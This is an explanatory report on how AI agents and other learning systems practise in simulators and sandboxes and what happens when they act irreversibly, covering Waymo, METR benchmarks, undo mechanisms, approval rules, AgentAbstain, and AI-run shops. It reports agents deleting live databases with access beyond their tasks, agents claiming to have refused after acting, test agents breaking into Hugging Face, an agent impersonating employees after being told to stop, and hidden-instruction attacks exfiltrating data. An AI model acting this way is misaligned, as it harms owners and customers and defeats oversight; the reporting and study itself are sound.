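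Developers can also use video models to test a policy before it runs on a robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team ran eight versions of a robot policy inside a video model and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The simulator could predict which versions would do better. This helps a developer decide which policy to try first, but a correct ranking does not show how often the best policy will break something.

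### Waymo

Waymo has run both driverless taxis and driving simulators for years. Its latest simulator, the Waymo World Model, is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos (Waymo, 2026). Waymo trained it further to generate what its cars' cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, would record.

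In Waymo's simulator, engineers can take a recorded drive and change the car's decision, move other vehicles, redraw the road or describe the weather they want. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as a Waymo car would perceive it. Waymo says most driving simulators learn only from a company's own road data, whereas Genie 3 adds knowledge of things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of the simulator's accuracy or its effect on real driving.

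Waymo relies on both real and simulated driving. In 2021 it reported 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. In February 2026 it reported nearly 200 million miles without a human driver and "billions" in simulation. By the end of June, its driverless total had reached 271.3 million miles.

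Simulated miles cannot replace real ones as a measure of safety, because engineers decide how often a simulated pedestrian steps into the road. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in about one serious-injury crash per five million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 14 million real miles without such a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven far enough for this comparison, and its published safety data cover driverless operation to June 2026.

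| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In absolute numbers, this is about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo did the analysis itself and acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, partly because people do not report all their crashes. The human figures leave out freeways.

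Independent evidence also suggests that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its report, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's own mistakes came from too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

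The first Understanding AI essay argued that Waymo's software did not seem to have become better than human drivers overall, even after thousands of simulated lifetimes. These results show that it is now clearly better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes on ordinary streets. It is unknown how much of this advantage comes from simulation, because the cars also have sensors that people lack and learn from a growing record of real driving. Nobody outside the company can compare them with Waymo cars whose software was not trained in simulation.

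The essay also observed that the cars did not yet use freeways and had trouble following directions from police officers. Waymo opened freeway service in California in November 2025 but paused it in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. In November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Regulators pointed out that the company had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped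 freeway rides in its other markets too.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on 30 November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind the second recall. An officer signalled the car to stop, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. If this account is right, the car needed to remember the instruction after it lost sight of the officer, and a simulator that generates realistic images would have helped only if its scenes included officers who disappear from view while their instructions still apply.

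Floods show most directly that simulating an event does not ensure that the policy can handle it. Waymo published its simulated flood in February 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars failed to stop at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports. The company has not said whether its cars had practised in floods like this one. The published simulation showed a suburban street under standing water, while the fault concerned faster roads, where the cars might slow down for water without stopping. Waymo first tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, which makes its cars less likely to meet a flood while engineers work on what they should do in one.

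## How do language-model agents practise, and what happens when they act for real?

Waymo needs a learned simulator because nobody can copy a street, but an engineer can duplicate a program, its files and a small database in seconds. Developers of language-model agents therefore let the agents practise on copies and delete the copies afterwards, so mistakes in practice do about as little harm as mistakes in a video game. The agents then work on live systems, where some of the same actions cannot be undone.

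### Practising on copies

A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment that engineers can restore, and in which an agent's actions should have no outside effect. Reinforcement learning in sandboxes typically works like this:

1. Engineers prepare a starting state, such as a code repository with a bug, and write a task and a program that scores the result.
2. The training system makes several identical copies of the starting state.
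3. The agent attempts the same task once in each copy.
4. The scoring program checks each result, for example by running tests on the repaired code.
5. The training system adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts.
6. The training system deletes the copies and moves on to another task.

In a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, step 5 compares each attempt with the others in its group. Leaving out a scaling factor, the *advantage* of an attempt is

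advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

If two of eight attempts score 1 for passing and six score 0 for failing, the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing attempt has one of −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the passing ones. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

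This is model-free learning with a reset before each attempt. An agent can delete every file in one copy without affecting the other seven. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, points out that any task a program can grade can become a training environment, and that developers train their models extensively on such tasks.

The scoring program also determines what counts as a mistake. Suppose the database agent practises on copies of a degraded database that has no backup, and an attempt scores 1 if the database works again within six hours. Patching succeeds 47% of the time and rebuilding 90% of the time, so training makes the agent more likely to rebuild. A rebuild that destroys the data scores 0, the same as a patch that takes too long. Patching is still the better policy on the live system, where lost data cannot be recovered.

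Engineers can deduct points for lost data. In this example, where a success earns 1 point, patching scores better than rebuilding only if they deduct more than 4.3 points for each loss. But if the company has a working backup, rebuilding is the better policy, and such a large deduction would train the agent to patch instead. The right deduction depends on facts about the live system that the sandbox may not contain.

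Rare accidents are another difficulty. If a command destroys data once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no data loss, so the command looks harmless in those groups.

Tests of finished agents often have similar gaps in their scoring. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, finds that several tool-use benchmarks count an irreversible payment, deletion or message as correct if it satisfies the task, even if the information behind it later turns out to be out of date.

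### Which tasks can engineers copy?

Office software is now fairly easy to imitate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 42 sandboxes with 541 tools for *AgentAbstain*, a test described below. The sandboxes cover jobs such as booking travel and managing files. Each had to pass automated checks before entering the collection, but nobody curated them by hand. Three people later examined 100 pairs of tasks, and each rated at least 94% of them as well designed.

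A sandbox copies the software and data, but usually not the people and institutions that respond to them.

| Task | What engineers can copy | What the copy usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | The code and its tests | Users who rely on the old behaviour |
| Correcting customer records | The database, with invented customers | Colleagues editing the same records |
| Emailing an invoice | A mail server that delivers nothing | A customer who reads it and pays |
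| Issuing a refund | A test version of the payment service | The bank, and money that really moves |

Sandboxes often leave out chance, too. In the sandboxes of Liu and colleagues, the same call in the same state always gives the same result, so any difference between runs comes from the agent. Such a sandbox cannot simulate a rebuild that fails one time in ten unless the engineers add the cause of the failure to the state.

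### Practice is harmless only in a sealed sandbox

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Testing relies on the same isolation as training. OpenAI could delete its sandboxes afterwards, but that could not undo the break-in.

If an agent gets out of its sandbox during training and finds something that raises its score, such as the answers to its task, the next update makes it more likely to get out again.

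### What happens when a benchmark forgives mistakes

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. The horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Those models are now outdated, but the paper also examined how its tasks differ from real work.

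One difference is that very few of the tasks penalise a single mistake, which Kwa and colleagues explain kept down the cost of having people do the same tasks for comparison. The tasks are also scored automatically and involve no other agents to work with or against. Resources are seldom scarce, and little changes unless the agent acts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* uses these differences to argue that people can easily read too much into even METR's stricter figures, which require success 80% of the time.

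To see how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, one point for each.

| Concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| Mistakes and resources | Limited resources; hard to reset; irreversible mistakes likely |
| Surroundings | Changing environment; unclear causes; opponents who exploit weaknesses; real-time coordination |
| Goals and checking | Scoring not fully automatic; scoring not fully explained; unstated requirements; no way to check an answer |
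| Nature of the work | Taken from real life; novel situation; information to seek out; agent must modify itself or its tools; agent must improve itself |

The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But the trend over time was similar for messy and clean tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, the success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups.

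This is good evidence that models were also improving at messy work. It is much weaker evidence about irreversible actions, because the analysis adds all 16 factors together, and two tasks with the same score may share none of them. The definition of "hard to reset" also assumes that the agent does nothing obviously terrible, such as wiping the whole environment, so a task can count as easy to reset even if the agent could delete everything.

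Part of the progress came from better recovery after a mistake. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 consisted of repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for the later o1. This skill helps when a second attempt is possible. The newer models still tended to guess how an unfamiliar system worked and to read its documentation only after an error. A wrong guess wastes a little time in a sandbox, but it could delete data on a live system.

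In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In March, it reported that the strongest models were approaching the limits of what these tasks could measure, which made the results more sensitive to how researchers analysed them. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

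A note by one of the paper's main authors, published about nine months later, still lists messiness as a difference between the test tasks and real work, and adds that some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot yet measure a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 very varied tasks for each range of task lengths and almost no scoring errors. An agent that does 50 jobs a day and succeeds 98% of the time still fails about once a day, so it matters a great deal whether somebody can repair the failures.

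### What software can and cannot undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The incidents described at the start show why all three matter. A copy of Grigorev's database existed, but only Amazon's staff could restore it. Railway recovered the PocketOS data, but by then customers had turned up for cars that the rental firms had no record of.

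Software offers several ways to meet the conditions or to work around them.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Saves the whole state for later restoration | Restoring it erases everything since |
| Staged write | Holds a change as a draft until a separate step makes it live | No help after that step |
| Soft deletion | Hides a record and deletes it only after a delay | Somebody has to notice in time |
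| Compensating action | Offsets an earlier action with a new one, such as a refund | Leaves costs and traces behind |
| Approval | Makes the agent wait for a person's consent | The person may miss the mistake |

Suppose the company saves a snapshot of its database at 9:00. At 9:10 the agent wrongly cancels 300 orders. By 9:30 the system has emailed all 300 customers and refunded 50 of them £40 each. Staff have also entered 12 new orders. The owner then notices the mistake and restores the snapshot.

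| Item | After the restoration |
|---|---|
| 300 cancelled orders | Active again |
| 12 new orders | Gone from the database |
| 300 emails | Still in the customers' inboxes |
| 50 refunds, £2,000 in total | Still in the customers' accounts, with no record in the database |

The database now looks as it did at 9:00, but the company will ship goods to 50 customers it has already refunded. To avoid this, it needs a log of payments and messages that the restoration does not change. It also has to send corrections and ask for the £2,000 again, and some customers may refuse. If the company had held all emails and refunds for an hour, the owner could have cancelled them at 9:30, before any money or messages went out, and reversed only the 300 changes.

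Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated part of this problem with text files. They had an agent edit a file, let somebody else edit it afterwards, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the saved file erased the other person's work. A program that compared the versions could keep later edits if they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

A staged write also helps with the risky rebuild. The agent can copy the degraded database to a spare server, rebuild the copy and check it before switching over. If each rebuild has a 10% chance of destroying the data, the agent needs 1.1 attempts on average, without risking the original. The company still has to transfer any records that arrive during the rebuild. Vanlightly recommends similar methods from database design, such as append-only logs, which record a correction as a new entry instead of overwriting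 the old one.

### How often should an agent ask first?

Approval is the last defence against actions that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi built a program that classifies an agent's tool calls by how reversible they are and asks for consent before the risky ones. Of the 536 tools on their list, 203 can do more than read. They put 115 of these in the least reversible class, which includes any tool that sends content to outsiders.

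Researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often different rules would have made the agent stop for approval. Some runs contained attacks, which hid instructions in text the agent read. In 29 runs with a successful attack, the researchers could identify the harmful action.

| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
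| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Also track data the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 additional cases involved visits to web pages. Visiting a page looks like reading, but the request can send private data to whoever runs the site, and nobody can take that data back. A list of dangerous commands that covers only deletions and payments would not include these visits.

Under either rule, an agent asks for approval about 1.6 times per ordinary run. If a company's agents did 1,000 such runs a day and each request took 30 seconds to check, checking them would take about 13 hours. People who approve that many requests may well stop reading them carefully.

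Waghmare and Sufi tested their own tool, and their classifications are still drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings agreed with the list and 67 put the tool being rated in a less reversible class. Some disagreements were about whether to count everyone who might be notified of a change. Even with time to think, it can be hard to judge what lasting effects an action would have.

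### What agents have destroyed

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform writes and runs software. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted a live database with thousands of entries, Tom's Hardware reported. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin said that a supposedly impossible rollback had worked. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as reversing database changes.

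Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then began separating development and production databases automatically. Replit also improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan.

In the PocketOS case of April 2026, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing, when a login failed. According to the founder's account in NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The token was created for managing web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete volumes. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. In fact, the volume held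 the live data and the recent backups. Until the cloud provider Railway recovered the data, the company's newest full backup was three months old.

A newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake three months later. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the model confused a developer's production environment with the test environment and destroyed the database.

| Case | What the agent could reach | What it deleted | What people recovered |
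|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The live database, from development | The live database | The data, by rollback |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | The live system and its snapshots | Both | The database, with Amazon's help |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live storage, through a stray token | The database and recent backups | Apparently everything, through Railway |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The live system, with unrestricted rights | The live database | Only part, from backups |

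In all four cases the agent had permission to delete things that its task did not require it to touch. Restricting that permission would have prevented the losses regardless of the agent's judgement. The accounts are not enough to estimate how often agents cause such losses, because nobody has counted the runs that ended well. They also provide no evidence that practising in sandboxes made the agents careless, although a wrong guess about the environment does no lasting harm in a sandbox.

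An agent can also be wrong about what its own actions have done. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded, and each move destroyed a file. When the user asked it to undo the moves, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on systems outside the agent, since the error that caused the damage can also prevent the agent from repairing it.

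### Do agents recognise when they should stop?

AgentAbstain tests whether agents can tell when to act and when to refuse or ask a question. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should do the job. In the other, Liu and colleagues changed one detail so that it shouldn't, for example by removing a necessary tool or adding conflicting evidence. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

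Of 17 models tested in the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks they should do but only 59% of those they should decline. Newer models have since replaced most of them, so these scores don't show how well the best current models would do.

The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of cases that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of cases that only required information. Some changes are easy to reverse, so this comparison does not isolate irreversible actions. Still, an agent that took permanence into account should have been noticeably more cautious in the cases that involved an action.

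Sometimes the agent acted first and noticed the problem later. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 115 runs, the agent carried out the critical action or delivered the forbidden result and then claimed to have refused. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have declined, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

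In tasks where the warning appeared only during the work, the agent had already received it in 74% of the failures and went ahead anyway, so a lack of information does not explain most of these failures.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used a harsher rule: a single action that the situation does not allow ends the attempt and counts as a safety violation. The agents rarely recognised that a goal was impossible, though they almost never gave up on a possible one. Changing the prompt or the agent design made little difference to how well they planned.

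Newer models are better at holding back in some families but not in others. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude models correctly held back 13 percentage points more often than older ones, and newer Gemini models 22 points more often. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at completing tasks but worse at declining them when they should. Because a program can generate and score such pairs, developers could presumably also train models on them, rewarding correct refusals.

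## What has happened when learning systems ran businesses and infrastructure?

Waymo's taxis are the best-known learning system used outside simulation, but engineers and researchers have also let such systems run cooling plants, a fusion experiment and several small shops. The table compares four projects. The power-grid agents have so far run only simulated grids, and the shopkeeper is a language model that nobody trained for the job.

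| | Building cooling, 2021 | Power-grid contests, from 2019 | Fusion experiment, 2022 | Office shop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records from the plant itself | Simulated grids | Simulated plasma | General text, nothing specific to the shop |
| Simulator | None | For training and testing | For all training | A separate benchmark, not used for training |
| Actions allowed | 12 settings, within 59 limits | Mainly switching and rerouting lines | Voltages of 19 magnetic coils | Prices, stock, messages to customers |
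| Fallback | The old controller | None, a blackout ends the run | The experiment ends within seconds | Staff who check purchases |
| Result | 9% and 13% less energy | Better than simple baselines | Plasma held in the intended shapes | Losses, later mostly profitable weeks |
| Learning after deployment | Daily retraining | Not deployed | None | Only notes, while staff changed the model and tools |

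### Cooling without a simulator

In 2018 Gamble and Gao of DeepMind and Google reported that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling of Google's data centres and saving about 30% of the energy on average. Operators could take back control at any time. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how a similar algorithm ran the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

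They had no accurate simulator of either plant, so the agent learned from the plant's own records. Every five minutes, it chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps:

1. The agent generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits on its actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, and how 24 sensor readings with limits of their own would respond.
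3. The agent discarded any combination that might break a sensor limit. If the water had to stay below 45°F and the networks predicted 44.6°F on average, with a spread of 0.5°F, the agent rejected the combination because 44.6 + 0.5 is more than 45.
4. Usually it took the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks. On 5% of steps it favoured promising combinations on which the networks disagreed, in order to learn more.

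Luo and colleagues retrained the networks each day on the data collected so far. They used model-free learning on a real system, with pessimism for ordinary decisions and a little optimism for exploration.

The old controller's records were less useful than the engineers had hoped. The controller followed fixed rules and rarely varied its settings, so the networks could predict energy use well while ignoring the settings. Such networks are useless for choosing between settings, an example of the coverage problem in offline learning. To detect the problem, the engineers wrote a few dozen tests based on their knowledge of the equipment. For example, the predicted energy use should rise if two chillers run when one would do. The engineers then chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained only on data from days when the agent was in control, although the old controller had produced about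 ten times as much.

The agent had little data by the standards of the earlier sample-complexity bounds. It made about 290 decisions a day and had control on alternate days for three months, for a total of roughly 13,000 decisions, about 650 of them exploratory. This was enough partly because the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes, or three steps. Engineers handled the slower decisions. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run. The order in which the chillers took turns affected wear over several weeks, and Luo and colleagues left that decision out of the trial.

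If the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the old controller took over, and a person had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. People at DeepMind and Trane, the company that managed the buildings' controls, could also switch the agent off. The worst likely outcome of a bad five-minute decision was some wasted electricity or slightly warm water.

Luo and colleagues measured the savings by comparing hours with similar weather and cooling demand, leaving out the first two hours after each change of controller. The agent used 9% less energy than the old controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the sensor limits about as often. The old controller had been tuned before the trial, so the agent might save more in an ordinary building. But it saved less on hot days with high demand, and the trials took place in milder seasons. Savings grew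 over time at one site, but the weather and the software also changed, so the increase does not prove that the agent kept improving through learning.

Luo and colleagues found that no existing algorithm worked without substantial changes, and that each building needed a lot of expert attention. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case, because no public primary source establishes that their controller used reinforcement learning rather than planning with predictions. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their algorithm similar to the data-centre one, which is some evidence that it was reinforcement learning, although nobody outside the company can check.

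### Power grids

A mistake can do much more harm on a transmission grid than in a cooling plant. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, share a load of 240. If one fails, each of the others has to carry 120, so protective switches disconnect them too and the area loses power. Operators can sometimes prevent this by changing how lines connect at a substation, which sends the power along different routes at almost no cost. But a large grid has too many possible arrangements to check them all in time.

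Because reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) rules out training on the physical grid. The French grid operator RTE instead started Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions on simulated grids. In the first competition, held in 2019, agents had to keep a small grid running for several simulated days, making a decision every five minutes. They scored more for leaving spare capacity on the lines and nothing for a run that ended in network failure. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), reinforcement learning produced the best results.

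*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes how the winning team's agent first imitated example decisions, rather than starting from random actions, and then improved by a form of Q-learning. The grid had 20 lines and 5 generators in 2019, and 59 lines and 22 generators in 2020. Later rounds added attacks on the grid, changes in where the power came from, and a requirement to warn a human operator when the agent predicted trouble.

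These results show that agents can learn to run a simulated grid whose physics engineers know well, but they are weaker evidence that agents could run a live one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) said that research on real-time control was still at its very beginning and that competitors had partly tailored their methods to the contest rules. No grid operator appears to have publicly reported giving such an agent control of a live transmission grid since then. An agent could more easily start as an adviser, as long as the operator has time to check its suggestions before a line overloads.

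### Plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. The plasma quickly becomes unstable if the fields are wrong. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy to control a tokamak. The policy received about 90 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, which is too fast for any mentor to answer a question before the next decision.

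Degrave and colleagues trained their policy entirely in a simulator that physicists had written from the equations for plasma and magnetic fields. They used domain randomization, varying properties such as the plasma's electrical resistance, and discouraged the policy from entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. They then ran the policy on a real tokamak in Lausanne without further training. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the policy, which held the plasma in several shapes and once kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

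This is strong evidence that training in a good simulator can be enough for a fast and unfamiliar task on real hardware. It is weaker evidence about permanent mistakes, because each experiment lasts only a few seconds and a research machine of this size can usually lose its plasma and run again. In a power plant, a sudden loss of plasma could damage the walls.

Physicists do not have equally good equations for everything that happens in a plasma. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo and colleagues therefore trained an industrial-scale simulator on records of past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The records were useful partly because researchers had often let a common instability happen. The team used the simulator to train a policy that avoids this instability, and the policy then worked on the tokamak itself. In October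 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would work together on controlling SPARC, a larger tokamak that was still under construction. Work on tokamak control has therefore moved on to new machines, but it remains a tool for experiments.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop takes few decisions an hour, but their consequences can last for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether language models can run a simulated vending machine over a long period. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is easy, but performance often declined over time. Some models made a profit in most runs, yet every model had runs in which it misunderstood a delivery or forgot an order and never recovered. Andon Labs, which created the test, later released a second version that covers a full simulated year, and an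 arena in which several agents compete (*AutoVend*, 2026).

Andon Labs and Anthropic then tried the same business with real customers. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic reports that a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

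The shop lost money. An employee offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Its largest loss came after a customer joked about metal cubes, which Claudius then bought and sold for less than they cost. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

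That last mistake shows a limit of this kind of agent. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so the agent could learn from experience only through its notes and the recent conversation. By contrast, the Q-learning agent in the earlier examples lowers its estimate after a loss.

Other agents have struggled as Claudius did. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines, run by six different models, that had taken more than $14,000 in sales by August 2025. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff. During a "happy hour", one agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own count, it had accepted orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill and bring in $40.

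The agent asked Andon Labs for advice about the Cybertruck orders and cancelled them. Human reviewers stopped another email, in which an agent asked MIT about licensing its algorithms. The agents' absurd promises did little harm because people still carried out the consequential steps, and because the customers were mostly technology workers trying to fool the agents. An ordinary customer with a signed contract might have insisted on delivery.

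### What changed in the second phase?

In December 2025, Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) described a much better business. As the second phase went on, weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the project grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic had changed several things:

- Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model.
- Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, and collect payment before ordering.
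- New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.
- A second agent took charge of custom clothing and gifts.
- A third agent acted as chief executive, set sales targets and approved financial decisions.

Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. The AI chief executive probably helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but refunds tripled, and it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. An agent that checks another would presumably be more useful if it made different mistakes.

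These comparisons are not a controlled experiment, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and the customers had grown tired of asking for discounts. The shop improved mostly because people learned from its mistakes and rebuilt the system around the model.

Some of the remaining errors could have had lasting legal consequences. Claudius and the chief executive were ready to agree a fixed price for onions for delivery in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It still could not pay suppliers directly, so a person had to check every purchase. Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench are useful only up to a point, because real customers produced situations that nobody had thought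 to simulate.

### A store and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs gave its agents larger businesses. One agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and was told to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, chose suppliers and set prices. It also made scheduling mistakes and ordered far too much of some goods. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, which relies on news reports, puts the shop's early revenue at only $2,000. Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the website of the shop, Andon Market, that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consulted its human board when a tool failed or it was unsure about strategy. The post is a first-hand account, but an agent's description of its own independence needs checking against records.

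Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and, when fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the spending may have been one-off opening costs, so these figures do not show whether the café could support itself.

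Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office under the names of Andon Labs employees because it expected officials to answer a person faster. This was a more serious problem than the unwanted eggs, which cost little. After the company told Mona to stop, it wrote again under a different employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

Andon Labs limits the harm its agents can do to people. It formally employs the workers in both businesses and guarantees the pay of those in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgement alone. The agent can therefore practise managing a real business while the owner absorbs the worst losses. An owner can afford this for a café but hardly for a factory.

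### How firms learn when they cannot start over

Companies had to make irreversible decisions long before they had learning agents. One of their methods is simply to wait until they know more. Suppose a project costs 100, and in a year's time the company will learn whether it is worth 180 or 60, with equal odds. Investing now gains, on average,

½ · 180 + ½ · 60 − 100 = 20

If the company waits, it invests only if the answer is 180, and gains 80 half of the time. At a discount of 10% for the year's delay, this is worth

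½ · (180 − 100) / 1.1 ≈ 36

Waiting is better by about 16, even though investing now is profitable on average. Economists call the chance to decide later a *real option*, and Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard account. Waiting helps because the company can avoid a loss of 40 that it could not recover. If it could return a bad project for a full refund, investing now would gain 40 on average, ignoring interest on the refund, and there would be no reason to wait.

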